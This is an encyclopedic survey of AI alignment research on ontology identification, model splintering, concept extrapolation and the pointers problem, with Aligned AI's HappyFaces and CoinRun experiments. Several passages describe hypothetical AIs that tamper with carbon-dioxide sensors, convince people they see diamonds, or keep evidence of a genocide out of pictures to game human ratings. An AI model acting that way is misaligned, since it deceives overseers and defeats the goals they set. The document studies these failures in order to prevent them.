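An agent with common sense that learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, and that a bond is really a sharing of electrons. This is an example of utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a utility function so that they refer to the intended things in a new ontology. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that there are no candidate formulas for it. De Blanc's rule is arguably a candidate, although it works only for small models and can reverse a goal, as it might for the lamp in the sealed room.

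Rebinding may require a decision that the old goal left open. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but its nucleus has two extra neutrons. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have meant to include or exclude it. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond includes carbon-14, but only because he knew about neutrons and allowed "any number" of them.

Whether the agent counts carbon-13 as carbon matters little for diamonds. About 1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has one more neutron than carbon-12. If the agent counted only carbon-12 atoms bonded to four other carbon-12 atoms, a natural diamond would still get about 95 per cent of its full score.

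Yudkowsky's other example is whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something people should care about a great deal. Anyone who has met only typical people and typical objects can use the word "person" without difficulty. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a creature that has only some of them. A chimpanzee can plan and empathise, but has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language. Even knowing every fact about its brain would not settle whether it is a person.

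A formula that restated "person" in terms of brain regions would still answer the moral question of what counts as a person. De Blanc's rule might map a chimpanzee partly to "person" and partly to "not a person" and give it the average of the two values, a moral judgment that nobody had made. Yudkowsky suggests that researchers may need to separate the formal task from the moral one. For example, an agent could rebind "carbon" to include at least carbon-12 and ask people about the other cases.

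Yudkowsky explains human despair about physics in similar terms. People's desires evolved alongside particular mental representations, such as the brain's way of simulating other people through empathy. Picturing a collection of atoms does not trigger those desires, so someone who hears that everything is made of atoms may conclude that nothing matters. Dai had feared that human values might have no principled translation into physics. On Yudkowsky's account, the despair arises from how people picture atoms, so it is not evidence for Dai's concern.

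### Better data structures before new physics

AIXI-atomic tracks every atom in the universe, which no real agent could do. A realistic agent would have what Yudkowsky calls a multi-level map. It would think about the shape of an aircraft's wings when doing aerodynamics, and about atoms only when doing chemistry. It would also keep finding more efficient ways to represent things.

Suppose programmers have located the carbon atoms in such an agent's model and written a function that counts them. The agent then discovers it can save memory by storing a one-carat diamond as a single object with a volume and a crystal type, instead of as a list of about 10<sup>22</sup> atoms. Its beliefs about physics and this diamond have not changed, but the function now counts no carbon atoms there.

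Yudkowsky expects a change of this kind long before an AI discovers new physics. If he is right, designers will face the problem early, mostly in the form of unknown representation. They could know precisely what a diamond is but be unable to identify diamonds in the AI's model because a software improvement changed how it represents them.

### Ways to find a diamond

Multi-level maps may also offer a solution. If an agent has a concept of diamond as a hard, sparkling material, and a separate belief about what the material consists of, new physics changes only the belief, so a goal attached to the concept would carry over. Soares also thinks higher levels matter for describing goals, because people don't usually think about the things around them as atoms. However, according to Yudkowsky, nobody had yet proposed a formal way to do probability theory with several levels, even with unlimited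 computing power. The concept would also have to be precise, because cubic zirconia is hard and sparkling too, and an agent maximising "hard, sparkling material" would make whichever such material was easiest to produce.

Designers could also restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language they understand, which Yudkowsky calls a transparent prior. His deliberately unrealistic example is the dynamic Bayesian network, which describes the world as variables that influence one another from one moment to the next. Designers could then write a goal that refers to the cause of an image, which they could not look for in an arbitrary program. With a richer language of objects and categories, the best hypothesis might already include a category for diamond, say category 803,844.

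The designers would still have to find that category. They could write a program that searches the model for objects made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, each bonded to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. The agent would rerun the search whenever its model changed. This should work as long as its models contain something recognisable as those particles. Requiring six neutrons also excludes carbon-14, a choice the designers could easily make without noticing.

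The restriction has a weakness too, because a language that can describe any environment can also describe a simulator. The simplest network that fits the data might simulate some other program, and diamonds would be as hard to find in that program as in one of AIXI's programs. Yudkowsky hopes that, in the right language, the simplest hypothesis will describe the environment directly, and AIXI-atomic is an example of what can happen when it doesn't.

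The agent could instead start from images that people have labelled and identify diamonds as whatever causes the pictures of diamonds. Soares similarly suggests that a system could keep its labelled sense data and work out again what the labels refer to each time it finds a better world model. This has an advantage over a utility function written in terms of atoms, because sense data do not depend on any one theory of matter. Soares calls the idea promising but thinks formalising it would require new ideas.

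One obstacle is that a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light, the camera, the diamond and the underground pressure that formed it. More varied pictures would help. For example, if people use many cameras, no single camera can be the common cause. But somebody's belief that the object is a diamond would still be a cause of every picture. An agent that picked out this belief as the common cause would try to convince people that they were looking at diamonds. Researchers on eliciting latent knowledge, who also use the term "ontology identification", later made a similar confusion their main concern.

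Yudkowsky mentions a stranger difficulty, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An advanced AI might conclude that a distant superintelligence is simulating many AIs that it can't distinguish from itself. Its images would then most probably come from a simulation, and the superintelligence could choose what the AI took a diamond to be.

### Asking the programmers

When several things in a model fit the description of a diamond, the agent could average over them, but Yudkowsky would prefer it to ask which is meant. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, discusses a technique for this called active learning. The system keeps every rule that fits its examples and asks about cases on which those rules disagree. For example, a system learning to tell Soviet tanks from American ones might have pictures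 of Soviet tanks only on sunny days and American tanks only on cloudy days. It can't tell whether the tank or the weather matters, so it asks about an American tank in sunshine. The agenda notes that methods at the time usually assumed either very simple rules or new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones. The second assumption could easily fail for an agent that has just changed its ontology.

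The agent also has to be able to identify its programmers in order to ask them questions. If its goal system describes them as objects made of carbon atoms, it will no longer be able to identify them when carbon atoms disappear from its model. Asking the programmers was the main safeguard in Yudkowsky's 2001 design, and it would fail just when the agent needed it. Designers could define the programmers as the source of certain inputs, but the agent might then care more about the inputs than about the people. A more general definition, which would still apply if the agent got a new webcam, raises the original problem again.

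Yudkowsky thinks programmers might be easier for an AI to identify than most things because they are the cause of its code. He is also fairly hopeful that, in practice, people could keep the goal attached to the AI's model themselves if they can read updates to the model quickly enough, or if routine updates leave some levels of it intact.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that an AI would lose track of its programmers when it adopted a new physical theory. The AI could relearn what a programmer is the same way it first learned, or, more likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter argued that everyone already considers it a dead end to write out a model of the world and point to the valuable parts. People are tempted to do so here only because diamond is so easy to define, which makes the problem "an artifact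 of the toy example". The commenter later reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised this objection, and that MIRI researchers, when pressed, had given a subtler justification, which the commenter could not find in print.

This is a strong objection to AIXI-atomic as a model of how anyone would build an AI. It is a weaker answer to the problem in Soares's paper on value learning, where the system already learns its goal from examples. An AI that works out what "diamond" means in its new ontology has gained a true belief, but its designers must still ensure that its goal refers to whatever that belief is about. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the real world was a real problem, but found this a strange way to describe it. The 2016 agenda describes it in terms closer to the commenter's. None of its eight topics is called "ontology identification",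 but one, "generalizable environmental goals", covers how to build systems that robustly pursue goals about the state of the environment rather than about their sensory data.

### One problem or several?

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers have been using one name for several problems that differ greatly in difficulty. The first three kinds in the table involve a change in how finely a model describes things, and the last two a change of context.

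| Kind of problem | Example | Pärnpuu's suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | Find a "bridge law" that connects the terms of the two theories |
| Multiple realizability | Different brain states can all be pain | Gather more evidence, and in harder cases understand the theories |
| Incommensurability | "Mass" means different things to Newton and Einstein | Understand both theories, since neither logic nor more data is enough |
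| Environmental context | A language program that knew only letters begins to model punctuation | Test whether the old or the new model achieves the goal better |
| Social context | A society changes its mind about who counts as a person | Study how people speak and behave |

The classification explains why some cases look easy. "Carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons" is a bridge law, and an agent that had it could rebind most of its goal at once. But a bridge law connects terms in two theories that people can already read, so it helps little when the designers can't find carbon in the agent's model. Pärnpuu treats this difficulty as part of the technical background to all five kinds.

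Some of the examples of context don't require a new ontology. In one, an AI that drives people to work discovers how vast the universe is, and the value of each trip shrinks to almost nothing. But if the value of every action shrinks by the same factor, the AI still ranks them in the same order. It would behave differently only if the discovery gave it new options or changed the relative values of the old ones.

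Pärnpuu claims only that researchers should start with the easier cases. He allows that a single solution may eventually cover them all, since the human brain is one system that copes with many of them. He also notes that the problem had not yet arisen in practice, because programmers found it easier to intervene manually.

Other researchers asked whether ontology identification was separate from the problem of understanding human error. Under one proposal, an AI would learn a person's goals by watching them act. Since people plan with their own world models, the AI would infer the person's model and their utility function over it, $U_H$. It would then use a map $\phi$ from histories in its own ontology to histories in the person's, and adopt $U_{AI} = U_H \circ \phi$, as de Blanc's agent did with states. Critics replied that people make all kinds of mistakes, and that nobody knew how to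 infer goals from mistaken behaviour even with unlimited data. Acting on out-of-date physics is one such mistake, so a method that handled human error in general would handle this too, and without such a method the proposal would fail anyway.

The algebra partly supports the critics. Let $d$ describe how a person turns a utility function into behaviour, mistakes included, so that the AI observes $d(U_H)$. If $\phi$ has an inverse, this is the same as $d(U_{AI} \circ \phi^{-1})$. The AI can therefore treat the translation as the first step in a more complicated account of how people fall short of their goals, and no amount of observation will show which description is right. It has to learn the translation either way. Defenders of the proposal mostly agreed with the critics but argued for continuing because ontology identification might be enough on its own for concrete physical tasks, where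 an AI doesn't need to know a person's values in general, and because they saw few promising ways to attack the problem of human error directly.

A later objection is that animals already solve a version of the diamond problem when they look for food. Their tongues and noses react to the chemistry of sugar and fat, and they build their concepts of food on those reactions without having a definition of a nutrient. Taste seems harder to fool than sight, since films and photographs have replaced real sights far more than synthetic ingredients have replaced real food. Designers could give a diamond-maker a similar sense for diamond and let it learn the rest of the concept.

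Such a sensor would respond the same way whatever theory of matter the agent adopted, so it would survive an ontology shift for the same reason that AIXI's rewards do. De Blanc had noted that people and other animals rely partly on this sort of reinforcement. However, the agent might keep tasting a single diamond for ever. Animals can't do this with food because eating uses it up, but using up the diamonds would defeat the agent's purpose. A dedicated sense also makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it, just as saccharin can trigger the human sense of sweetness without any sugar.

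## Model splintering and the move from one imperfect model to another

The diamond-maker's goal fails when the agent discovers new physics or reorganises its data. Armstrong came to think that goals fail in the same way in much more ordinary circumstances. In a stub dated 13 January 2016 in LessWrong's list of posts on ontological crises, he suggested that an ontological crisis might be the same problem as an AI misbehaving outside its training environment. In both cases the AI has learned to respond to regularities in the world that are now missing, either because it has discovered that they were never what it took them for or because it has moved somewhere they don't hold.

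He expanded the idea in 2020, arguing that many proposals for safe AI look sound in one imperfect model of the world but become dangerously underdefined in a wider one. He called this model splintering. For example, an AI told to run a company and maximise its money would behave much like a human chief executive as long as laws, rivals and its own fallibility held it back. Without those limits, it might turn the universe into a money-making process that produced nothing of value.

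Armstrong wanted to study the step from one imperfect model to the next without assuming a perfect model at the end. Nobody has a complete theory of morality that a programmer could implement, but people regularly extend their moral rules of thumb to new cases. A rule only has to work in the situations an AI is likely to meet, not in every possible universe. An idealised agent can also fail to notice when it should be careful. For example, AIXI's algorithm handles the move from classical to quantum physics like any other update.

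### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong writes a model as $M = \{F, E, Q\}$. $F$ is the set of features the model can describe, such as the pressure in a vessel. $E$ is the set of environments, or combinations of feature values, in which the model is supposed to work. For Newtonian mechanics, $E$ would exclude speeds close to that of light. $Q$ gives the probability of some facts given others, written $Q(E_1 \mid E_2)$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are subsets of $E$.

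A second model, $M^* = \{F^*, E^*, Q^*\}$, is a refinement of $M$ if it covers at least the same environments and models them better, for instance by predicting more accurately. A map $q$ takes each environment in a subset $E^*_0$ of $E^*$ to its counterpart in $E$, and several environments in $E^*_0$ can share one counterpart.

Armstrong's example is the ideal gas law, which treats all gases alike. It predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole of gas in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation allows for the size and attraction of the molecules, and gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 for carbon dioxide. One coarse environment has become two, and $q$ maps both back to it by forgetting which gas is in the vessel. The finer model can still make predictions about coarse environments:

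$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big),$$

where $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of all fine environments that correspond to $E_1$. If half the vessels contain nitrogen and half carbon dioxide, $Q^*_0$ gives the two pressures equal probability, with an average of 23.5 bar.

Let $R$ be a reward function on the old model. Armstrong calls a reward function $R^*$ on the new model a refactoring of $R$ if $R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$ for every environment $e^*$ in $E^*_0$. This is de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$, except that $\phi$ is defined on every new state, while $q$ may be defined on only some of the new environments. $R^*$ can take any value on the rest.

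An agent rewarded for keeping the pressure low has no trouble with the new gas equation, because $q$ covers vessels of both gases. The goal is mainly at risk in environments that have no counterpart in the old model. Splitting one environment into many does not by itself splinter a goal.

Armstrong also takes the map $q$ as given, whereas de Blanc had tried to compute such a map. The formalism describes what can go wrong after somebody has matched the two models, but not how to match them.

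### When a patient is half dead

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. A police AI trained on that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing several deaths a week. The old definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together, until medical advances allowed one to occur without the others.

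Suppose an AI has learned to count deaths from an old hospital's records, then moves to a modern one. Its new model has two features. $H$ is 1 if the heart has stopped and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is 1 if the patient has permanently lost all brain function and 0 otherwise. The rule $wH + (1 - w)B$ fits the old records perfectly for any weight $w$.

| Heart | Brain function | Patients in old hospital | Patients in modern hospital | Deaths counted per patient |
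|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating | Present | 970 | 950 | 0 |
| Stopped | Lost | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Stopped for surgery | Present | 0 | 15 | $w$ |
| Kept beating by machines | Lost | 0 | 5 | $1 - w$ |

Every such rule gives 30 deaths in the old hospital. In the modern one the total is $35 + 10w$, which is 45 if only the heart matters ($w = 1$) and 35 if only the brain does ($w = 0$). With $w = \tfrac{1}{2}$, a patient in the middle of heart surgery counts as half a death.

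The weight doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. If $w = 2$, the rule still fits all the old records, but it counts a surgical patient as two deaths and a patient with a beating heart and no brain function as minus one. An AI that used this rule to minimise deaths would prefer that last condition to good health. Armstrong built a similar rule for sorting objects, which scored one feature in the wrong direction and still agreed with every training label.

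His preliminary definition said that a refinement splinters a reward function if two refactorings disagree in some environment that has a nonzero probability. Almost every refinement meets this definition, because there is always a silly refactoring, such as a rule that counts deaths correctly for everybody except one future patient. He therefore restricted the definition to "natural" refactorings, those with a simple definition in terms of the old reward and the new features. Under the restricted definition, a reward function splinters if it has no natural refactoring or has several that clearly disagree.

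Much then depends on what counts as simple, as Armstrong acknowledged, and that can change with the choice of features. A rule that is simple in terms of temperature may be awkward in terms of deviation from a standard temperature. Daniel Filan raised a related point in an episode of his AI safety podcast AXRP, *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, is longer almost every day than it has ever been, so every concept could in principle reverse its meaning at the next block. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but he would ignore such reversals unless something in a person's behaviour hinted at one, just as scientists ignore the possibility that emeralds will turn blue next year.

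A goal can also splinter without the AI noticing if its model changes in small steps. Suppose the hospital AI first moves to the modern hospital while it can still detect only heartbeats. "Count stopped hearts" is the only natural way to extend its goal. When it later learns to detect brain function, that rule still applies and nothing seems ambiguous. If it had compared its latest model with the old hospital's records, it would have found that two rules fit. Armstrong concluded that an AI should always check for splintering against the environment in which it learned its goal, not against its most recent model.

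### Side effects and sensors

Armstrong thought that most problems in AI safety were variants of splintering. One of his examples is attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an AI's side effects by penalising it for changing how well it could achieve various goals. In typical situations, this keeps the AI from gaining power or causing disruption. The penalty has an exact mathematical definition, but "power" and "side effect" do not, and Armstrong argued that in more general situations an AI could avoid the penalty without being limited as its designers wanted.

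He illustrated the difficulty with a plate of sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt. If the AI does nothing, a person at the end of the belt will eat the sushi, and the vase will fall off and smash. People want the AI to leave the sushi and rescue the vase. A rule that only compares the world with and without the AI's interference treats both cases the same, because each object is lost if the AI does nothing. To distinguish them, the AI also needs information about what sushi and vases are for.

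Wireheading fits the formalism more neatly. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI rewarded for lowering atmospheric carbon dioxide, measured by a network of sensors. In training, the readings always match the actual level. Once the AI's model includes the possibility of tampering, "less carbon dioxide" and "lower readings" become two different extensions of the same reward. An AI that checked for splintering would detect the difference and could ask which was meant before tampering with a sensor.

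Noticing the split doesn't settle which interpretation is correct. Armstrong told AXRP that the wireheading interpretation always explains the training data best, since the rewards match the readings exactly. He hoped that people could rule it out, and that the next best explanation would be close to what they wanted. For an AI trained on videos of happy people, for example, actual happy people would be a much simpler explanation of its rewards than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he believed this strongly but had not proven it.

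### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong calls the remedy concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of posts on the subject, defines it as the skill of safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. When the concept is a goal or a value, he and his colleagues call this value extrapolation.

Some concepts have only one plausible successor when a model changes. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview was energy, which remained clearly the same concept when physics moved from Newton to Einstein. Temperature has at least two plausible successors, because physicists now define it by how energy changes with entropy, while neuroscientists study why a day feels hot. Even a perfect translation into quantum physics would therefore not settle whether the owners of de Blanc's agent wanted a certain physical temperature or wanted to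 feel warm.

If several extensions are plausible, the AI can ask a person. This works when the person knows the answer and the AI lacks detail, but not when the person's own concept has splintered. Armstrong's example is honour, which once seemed a single, definite thing and now covers reputation, chastity, revenge and personal integrity, among other things. If Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour, he could not have told it which of these to keep.

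The AI can also compromise between rival interpretations, for example by maximising the sum of the logarithms of a plan's scores under each. A plan that scores 5 on both interpretations then beats one that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other. Armstrong described this as a placeholder and accepted Filan's objection that it fails if one interpretation is the exact opposite of the other.

He also suggested penalising any outcome that would have been improbable in training, so that an AI making people happy would not replace them with cheerful robots. But he thought a penalty on everything unusual would almost certainly be too strict to use, since even the date would eventually trigger it. Designers would have to list the features that are allowed to change. Without such a list, an AI that learned to drive by watching taxis has no basis for giving more weight to the passengers surviving than to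 the car being yellow, if both were true of every trip it saw.

### Smiling faces and misplaced coins

Armstrong co-founded Aligned AI to work on these ideas. The company launched in February 2022, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Aligned AI*. Later that year, the company released an image dataset called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, the word always matches the expression, so the labels could refer to either one. A second, unlabelled set includes some mismatches. An algorithm tested on the benchmark has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words.

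An algorithm that learned only to read the words, and did so for both tasks, would score 100 per cent on one and 50 per cent on the other, for an average of 75 per cent. Aligned AI reported 92.5 per cent when a tenth of the unlabelled images were mismatched. DivDis, an earlier algorithm for the same kind of task, works best when about half are mismatched.

The unlabelled images are essential because they show which features can vary independently. Armstrong gave AXRP the example of pictures showing one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. To a person, such a picture has two features, but a computer could treat any curve of either digit as a feature. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is top against bottom. If they mix left and right halves of digits, a different distinction is useful. This dependence is also a weakness. *Unraveling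 the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested DivDis and a similar method, and found that their success depended heavily on the mixture in the unlabelled data. In one simple task, DivDis found the correct rule when the misleading feature was unrelated to the true one, but not when the two usually conflicted. The study did not test Aligned AI's own method.

The company then tried CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through levels full of monsters and lava, and gets a reward only if it reaches a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand wall.

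In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated this with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent used a proprietary algorithm called ACE. It explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, recorded the first 50 moments of each, and compared them with its training data. From this it produced two candidate goals, "reach the right" and "get the coin". A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. In the full version, a person looked at one picture of success under each goal and chose the coin. The agent then practised on the new levels using its own estimate of that reward.

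| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE, no human answer | 65.42% |
| ACE, one human answer | 71.70% |

The paper describes the last result as a more than four-fold improvement, comparing ACE's lead of 16.2 percentage points over random rightward movement with standard training's lead of 3.6. ACE still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to know how many of those misses reflect a wrong goal rather than clumsy play. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. In one level both agents jump over the coin, and only the ACE agent turns back for it.

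*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had already found that agents made the mistake less often when more of their training levels had the coin in a random place. Randomizing the coin's position is simpler than using ACE, but designers must know in advance which features will stop occurring together. ACE found the two goals itself, although a person still had to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues left the task of getting the agent to make that choice for later papers.

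No such paper is known, nor is any experiment from 2026 that continues the programme. The company had already expanded into other work. The press release *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, published by Silicon Canals, lists a filter for harmful chatbot prompts from 2022 and tools for measuring and reducing gender bias in language models from 2023. By November 2025, Aligned AI (2025) was promoting a podcast and "AI Chaperones", which are meant to detect and prevent one-sided emotional relationships between people and chatbots.

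### How this differs from distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers already called much of this distribution shift, which occurs when the data a system receives in use come from a different probability distribution than its training data. Franklin and colleagues call splintering a variation of the resulting "out-of-distribution" behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues instead describe splintering as a cause of distribution shift.

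A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 proposal argued that distribution shift and model splintering are separate events. Suppose a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs has learned to tell them apart by colour. If it is then shown a white cat, the data are unfamiliar, but its features and probabilities have not changed. In the commenter's view, this is a distribution shift because it happens to the classifier. Splintering would require the classifier to revise its own model.

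A model can also splinter without a distribution shift. Yudkowsky's diamond-maker had seen no unusual data when it changed how it represented diamonds in memory, but its goal stopped working anyway. The term "model splintering" covers this case, which "distribution shift" leaves out, and it draws attention to the moment when the model changes, which is a good time for an AI to slow down or ask for help.

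Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if the same remedies worked for both. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention. Designers can guard against unfamiliar data by controlling the AI's surroundings or detecting when they change, but they can guard against a bad revision only by changing how the AI learns. Once either has happened, the options are much the same. Armstrong was mainly interested in what the AI could do at that point.

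The distinction is hard to apply to most neural networks. As the commenter noted, their list of inputs and outputs never changes, and everything they learn goes into the weights that connect the two. In Armstrong's notation, one can say $F$ is fixed and only $Q$ changes. Whether such a network has revised its ontology then depends on how one describes it, as it did when de Blanc considered merging all of an agent's models into one.

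Other parts of the proposal had precedents too. Another reader asked how splintering differed from underspecification, the existing term for cases where many predictors fit the training data equally well. The rival definitions of death fit that description. Armstrong said his advice to be cautious when a reward splinters was almost the same as an earlier method, inverse reward design, in which an AI considers every reward function that could explain its training and prepares for the worst of them.

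Armstrong told AXRP that all these cases lie on a continuum, from asking whether a repainted car is still a car to a complete change of ontology. He had made his formalism general enough to describe any of them, but then found it easy to construct examples where extrapolation succeeded and others where it failed. The formalism therefore can't predict which kind a real AI will face, and he had come to think this was mostly a question for experiment. Aligned AI's two experiments are both near the repainted-car end of the continuum. The faces, words and coins in the new images were all present in the old ones, and only their combinations or positions had changed. Neither experiment tested an AI whose goal referred to something missing from its new model.

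## The pointers problem, or how to refer to things in a person's world model

An AI that learns its goal from a person may never have shared that person's ontology. It builds a world model from its own data, while the person's values refer to things in a different model that exists only in the person's head. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asked what it would mean for the AI to act on those values. He considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time, except for AIs that only imitate people, which he thought had mostly unrelated problems.

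### Two worlds that look alike in pictures

In his opening example, an AI tries to find out what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already considers this important, the person probably won't notice it in the pictures, so they rank that world about as high as one without a genocide. If some pictures show mass graves, perhaps in a news broadcast, the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

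For example, suppose a world without a genocide is worth 0 to the person and a world with one is worth −100. If they see pictures with no graves, they still think there is a 1 per cent chance of a genocide, so they rate the world at −1. If they see pictures of graves, they are convinced that a genocide happened and rate the world at −100. An AI that maximises these ratings gains 99 points whether it prevents the genocide or just keeps the graves out of the pictures.

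The obvious remedy is for the AI to pursue what the person values rather than the person's estimate of it, but Wentworth argues that this is hard even to define. People care about the whole world, including strangers they will never meet, but they can't observe or think through all of it, so their values depend on facts they will never know. More data of the same kind would not supply all these facts, because people also care about differences between things that look the same, such as a happy smile and a forced one. A complete description in terms of molecules would not be enough either, because people think about what they value in terms of trees, cars and other people.

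Finally, some of the things people value may not exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what state of the world would satisfy this person. Their values seem to depend on both the actual state of the world and objects that may exist only in their model of it.

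The ghost in a person's model feels to them like a pointer to something real. The pointers problem is to find what such pointers refer to. Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model. He also asks what "correspond" means, since an AI needs a definition it can act on.

### Utility over things nobody observes

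Wentworth represents the person as an ideal agent who maximises expected utility. The agent's world model is a causal graph, a set of variables $X$ with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. The agent controls some of the variables, $X_a$, and sets them to the values $x_a$ that maximise

$$E[u(X) \mid do(X_a = x_a)].$$

The symbol $do$ means that the agent sets $X_a$ itself instead of observing it, so the calculation counts only what the action causes. Most of the other variables are latent. For example, a person infers that there is a tree from the light that reaches their eyes. The utility function $u$ depends mainly on latent variables such as the tree. The expectation $E[u(X)]$ is the agent's estimate of its utility, and $u(X)$ is the utility itself, which the agent may never learn. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living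 happily, but never find out whether this is true.

A latent variable can cause trouble for an AI in three ways. It may match nothing in the AI's model or in the world, like the ghost. The available data may not determine its value, just as even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video. Or the person may never compute it. A brain is too small to hold an estimate of everything in the world, so Wentworth assumes that the agent works out parts of its model only when a question requires them, as a computer program can define an endless list and calculate entries on request. The agent can still choose because it only has to compare its options. If its utility is a sum $f(X_1) + f(X_2) + \dots$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, it can ignore every other term. A person can therefore value the happiness of somebody they have never thought about.

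This makes values hard to learn from behaviour. If none of a person's choices affects $X_7$, their choices reveal nothing about how much they value it. In the comments on his post, Wentworth added that latent variables can drop out of the description entirely. Let $o$ be what the agent observes and $a$ what it does, and define

$$u'(o, a) = E[u(X) \mid o, a].$$

An agent that maximises $u'$ behaves exactly like one that maximises $u$. Suppose a person wants a friend to be happy and judges this by whether the friend smiles. An observer could equally well conclude that the person values smiles, but gives less weight to smiles that he or she has forced. The person would act the same way in either case, but an AI might be able to produce smiles in ways the person never could, and then it would matter a great deal which of the two the AI was maximising.

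Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures, doesn't solve the problem. The AI would then choose the action for which the person expects the highest $u$, since $u$ is defined only in the person's model. This works only if the person can predict what each action would lead to and their model can represent the action. A premodern thinker would have struggled to rank plans that involved genetic engineering. Wentworth concludes that if the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, and if it uses its own, the person's utility function may be undefined.

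### From one agent's two models to two minds

A reviewer on LessWrong called the question important "but not that novel". Wentworth had replaced de Blanc's finite state models with causal graphs, and de Blanc's single agent with a user and an AI. The reviewer was right that both problems need a map between two ontologies, but what a solution has to do changes when the old ontology is in the user's mind instead of the AI's.

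De Blanc could take the old model as given, but nobody has written down a person's world model. An AI can observe what the person says and does, and perhaps the brain as a physical system, but people can report only part of their own thinking, and not always reliably. De Blanc's programmers could also choose an initial ontology that was easy to translate, whereas a person's model already exists and contains mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had warned that an AI with a faulty model might represent human values badly. Wentworth replied that, because of the mistakes in the person's model, its variables might correspond to nothing in the AI's model even if the AI's model were perfect.

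The pointers problem can arise without an ontology shift. The temperature agent once had atoms in its model and lost them, but Wentworth's AI may never have had the person's concepts. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics would not be enough unless the AI could tell what a description in terms of the person's latent variables refers to. The AI does have one advantage over de Blanc's agent, which is that the person is still using the old model and can judge whether a translation is acceptable.

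### Depression and who decides what counts as a match

Wentworth took the word "pointers" from earlier posts by Abram Demski. Demski replied in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), which separated several problems that readers had been treating as one. One is ontology mismatch, which he took to be Wentworth's main subject. Even an AI that had learned a person's values perfectly would not know how to pursue them if they were expressed in a different ontology from the AI's own.

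The other problems would remain even if the two ontologies matched. People lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully, so somebody has to define what a better evaluation would be. A person's behaviour is also consistent with many different sets of values. Armstrong had shown that preferring simple explanations doesn't settle which set is right, and may even favour the opposite of the person's values. An AI told to satisfy human values also has a reason to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Errors in any of these matter because of Goodhart's law, which Demski states as the principle that optimising an approximation of someone's values is almost never good enough.

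His example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes a range of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose there are five symptoms, each present or absent. A model that allows any pattern among them needs 31 separate probabilities, while a model in which one hidden variable causes all five needs 11, one for the hidden variable and two for each symptom. A brain might adopt the hidden variable because it is simpler to use, and its owner might then come to want the variable set to "absent". An AI with plenty of memory could track all the links between the symptoms and have no variable for depression.

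Demski considers how such an AI could help. It shouldn't try to convince people that they are cured, and falling back on their cruder model would waste its knowledge. Wentworth would have the AI translate between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise that it has failed rather than use the best one available.

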